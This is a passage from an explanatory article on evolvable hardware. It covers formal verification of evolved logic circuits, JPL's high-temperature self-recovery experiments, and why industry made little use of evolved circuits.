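| 24 | 145 | 139 ms | 0.90 ms |
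| 32 | 215 | 57 seconds (estimated) | 1.3 ms |

They also tried the method on standard benchmark circuits that a conventional design tool had already simplified. The paper reports an average saving of 37.8% of the gates, but the eleven circuits in its results table average about 33% after 12 hours of evolution, ranging from 17% to 58%. Both averages are substantial, though the conventional tool needed far less computing time.

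Vasicek (2015), in *Cartesian GP in Optimization of Combinational Circuits with Hundreds of Inputs*, extended the method to 100 circuits, the largest with 16,158 gates and 2,176 inputs. Runs of 15 minutes removed 34% of the gates on average. Only about 0.5% of the mutated circuits still worked correctly, so nearly all the checking went into rejecting faulty ones.

To save time, Vasicek first tried each candidate on random inputs and sent it to the solver only if it passed. If the random tests are 1,000 times faster than the solver, the whole check becomes almost 20 times faster when 5% of candidates get through to the solver, but only twice as fast when half do.

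For most of the circuits, 64 random inputs exposed more than 90% of the faults. But for five circuits, 2,048 random inputs missed more than half. This is strong evidence that passing a couple of thousand tests doesn't make a circuit correct. If a candidate is wrong for one input in a billion, 2,048 random tests have about a 1 in 500,000 chance of finding the error.

A proof shows only that the candidate matches the original circuit, so an error in the original survives. The method needs a working circuit to start from and covers only circuits without memory. For multipliers, the solver's computation grows enormously as the number of inputs rises. Sekanina and Vasicek (2012), in *A SAT-based fitness function for evolutionary optimization of polymorphic circuits*, extended the method to circuits that switch between functions, as JPL's NAND/NOR gate does.

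The proof also covers only the logic, not whether a gate's output falls quickly enough, whether the circuit works in the cold, or whether it can drive the components connected to it. The tone discriminator could not have been verified this way, because it had no reference circuit and the logic diagram didn't account for its behaviour.

### Monitoring and fallback in service

Equipment may be able to detect problems that earlier checks missed. The self-reconfiguring electronics described in NASA Tech Briefs would restart the search whenever a circuit's error exceeded a set threshold, and stop once a new circuit performed well enough. In a simulation, the performance of an AND gate evolved for 27 °C deteriorated as the temperature rose to 180 °C, and a new search at 180 °C largely restored it.

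In *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (2004), Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues at JPL tested self-recovery on a real chip. They evolved each circuit at room temperature, heated the chip with a jet of hot air until the circuit's performance degraded, and then ran the search again at the higher temperature. Searches on this equipment could take as little as 20 seconds.

A rectifier, which passes only half of each wave, recovered most of its performance at 280 °C. Its error score was about 4,500 at room temperature and 6,000 after the new search, while random circuits averaged 100,000. An amplifier that had to double its input recovered at 245 °C, but people had designed its main part, and only the surrounding circuit evolved.

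A filter at 230 °C recovered less well. It had to let a 1 kHz tone through and suppress a 10 kHz tone.

| | Original circuit at 27 °C | Original circuit at 230 °C | New circuit at 230 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the 1 kHz tone, compared with the input | 141% | 25% | 112% |
| Drop in gain from 1 to 10 kHz | 14 dB | 4 dB | 7 dB |
| 10 kHz tone as a share of the 1 kHz tone, for equal inputs | 20% | 63% | 45% |

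The new circuit passed the wanted tone almost as strongly as before but removed much less of the unwanted one. That could be enough for some equipment but not all. Above 280 °C, the switches no longer responded to their control signals, so the search could not rearrange the circuit.

The processor that ran the search stayed at room temperature throughout. Kumar (2005), in *Temperature Tolerant Evolvable Systems Utilizing FPGA Boards and Bias-Controlled Amplifiers*, says the remaining problem with the approach is keeping that processor working. Stoica, Lacayo and colleagues (2005), in *Re-configurable Electronics Behavior Under Extreme Thermal Environment*, later operated JPL's transistor array and a commercial FPGA between -193 and 120 °C. This range is encouraging for cold places, but its upper end is well below the temperatures in the recovery experiments. Keymeulen and colleagues add that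 the real limits in practice will be failure rates and lifetimes, which a short experiment cannot measure.

A monitor also needs a correct output for comparison. In the laboratory, researchers could feed a known wave into the rectifier and check the result, but in service the input is not known in advance. The equipment would have to pause normal operation to run a test signal, or compare the circuit with a second copy, which might fail in the same heat.

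Keymeulen and colleagues mention a more cautious alternative, in which engineers evolve several circuits before launch and store them, and the spacecraft switches to a more suitable one when performance drops. This makes the equipment easier to approve, because inspectors can test the stored circuits in advance, which they can't do with circuits that evolve during the mission. When NASA approved the ST5 antenna and Sony approved the AIBO gait, both designs were finished and no longer changing.

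### Why industry made little use of evolved circuits

Few evolved circuits reached the market, even though engineers have all these methods. Pauline Haddow and Andy Tyrrell reviewed the field in a chapter of Stepney and Adamatzky's *Inspired by Nature* (2018). They write that, after almost 20 years, evolvable hardware was still solving only problems of the size and complexity that evolutionary computing had managed 20 years earlier. Its results seldom competed with traditional designs.

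Haddow and Tyrrell also criticise papers that present evolved logic as hardware without building it or using a realistic simulator, and they exclude such work from the field. A manufacturer would learn little from it, since most of the failures at JPL concerned timing, loads and other physical details that an idealised diagram leaves out.

Scale probably explains much of this. Vasicek and Sekanina separate it into two problems. The time needed to test every combination of inputs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and a large circuit needs a long encoding, which leaves a vast number of possible designs to search. Their proofs address only the first problem.

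Stoica and colleagues suggest that researchers avoided paying to manufacture evolved circuits because the circuits performed worse than conventional ones, or because nobody trusted them to work once built. In a 2012 article in the electronics press, *Whatever happened to evolvable hardware?*, Clarke recalls his excitement at reading about Thompson's work in the 1990s.

Vasicek evolved circuits with thousands of gates, so the limit on size was not absolute, but his search began with designs that already worked. Higuchi's phone filters also began with a conventional design, which the algorithm only adjusted. In electronics, evolution seems to have been easier to use for improving a circuit that people already understood than for inventing one.

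### Restrict the search or test harder?

Engineers therefore have to choose how much freedom to give the search. Thompson wanted evolution to use the physics that designers ignore, and he expected that freedom to produce far more powerful robot controllers. On this view, restricting the search to familiar designs gives up the main reason for using it, and engineers should instead test unusual designs more thoroughly.

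The argument for restrictions is that they prevent whole classes of failure, including ones nobody thought to test for. When the JPL group allowed inputs to connect only to control terminals, its circuits could drive one another, and the search for such circuits was almost ten times faster. Vasicek and Sekanina can prove their circuits correct because they allow only standard logic gates without feedback. Testing cannot give the same assurance about a free-form circuit that might depend on stray charge.

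Restrictions also don't have to make a design ordinary. JPL's NAND/NOR gate had a new arrangement of transistors even though the researchers had fixed how its inputs could connect. They restricted the gate's interface with neighbouring circuits but not its internal design. Restrictions would be a bigger drawback in work like Layzell's, where the radio receiver was interesting precisely because nobody had planned for it.

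None of these experiments compared the two approaches directly. For a circuit that a factory will copy thousands of times, restrictions look better, because wide testing can multiply the search effort by 150 and still miss a condition that nobody listed. Free search makes more sense for research into new sensors, or where the factory tunes and tests every unit, because a design that works on only one chip may be good enough.
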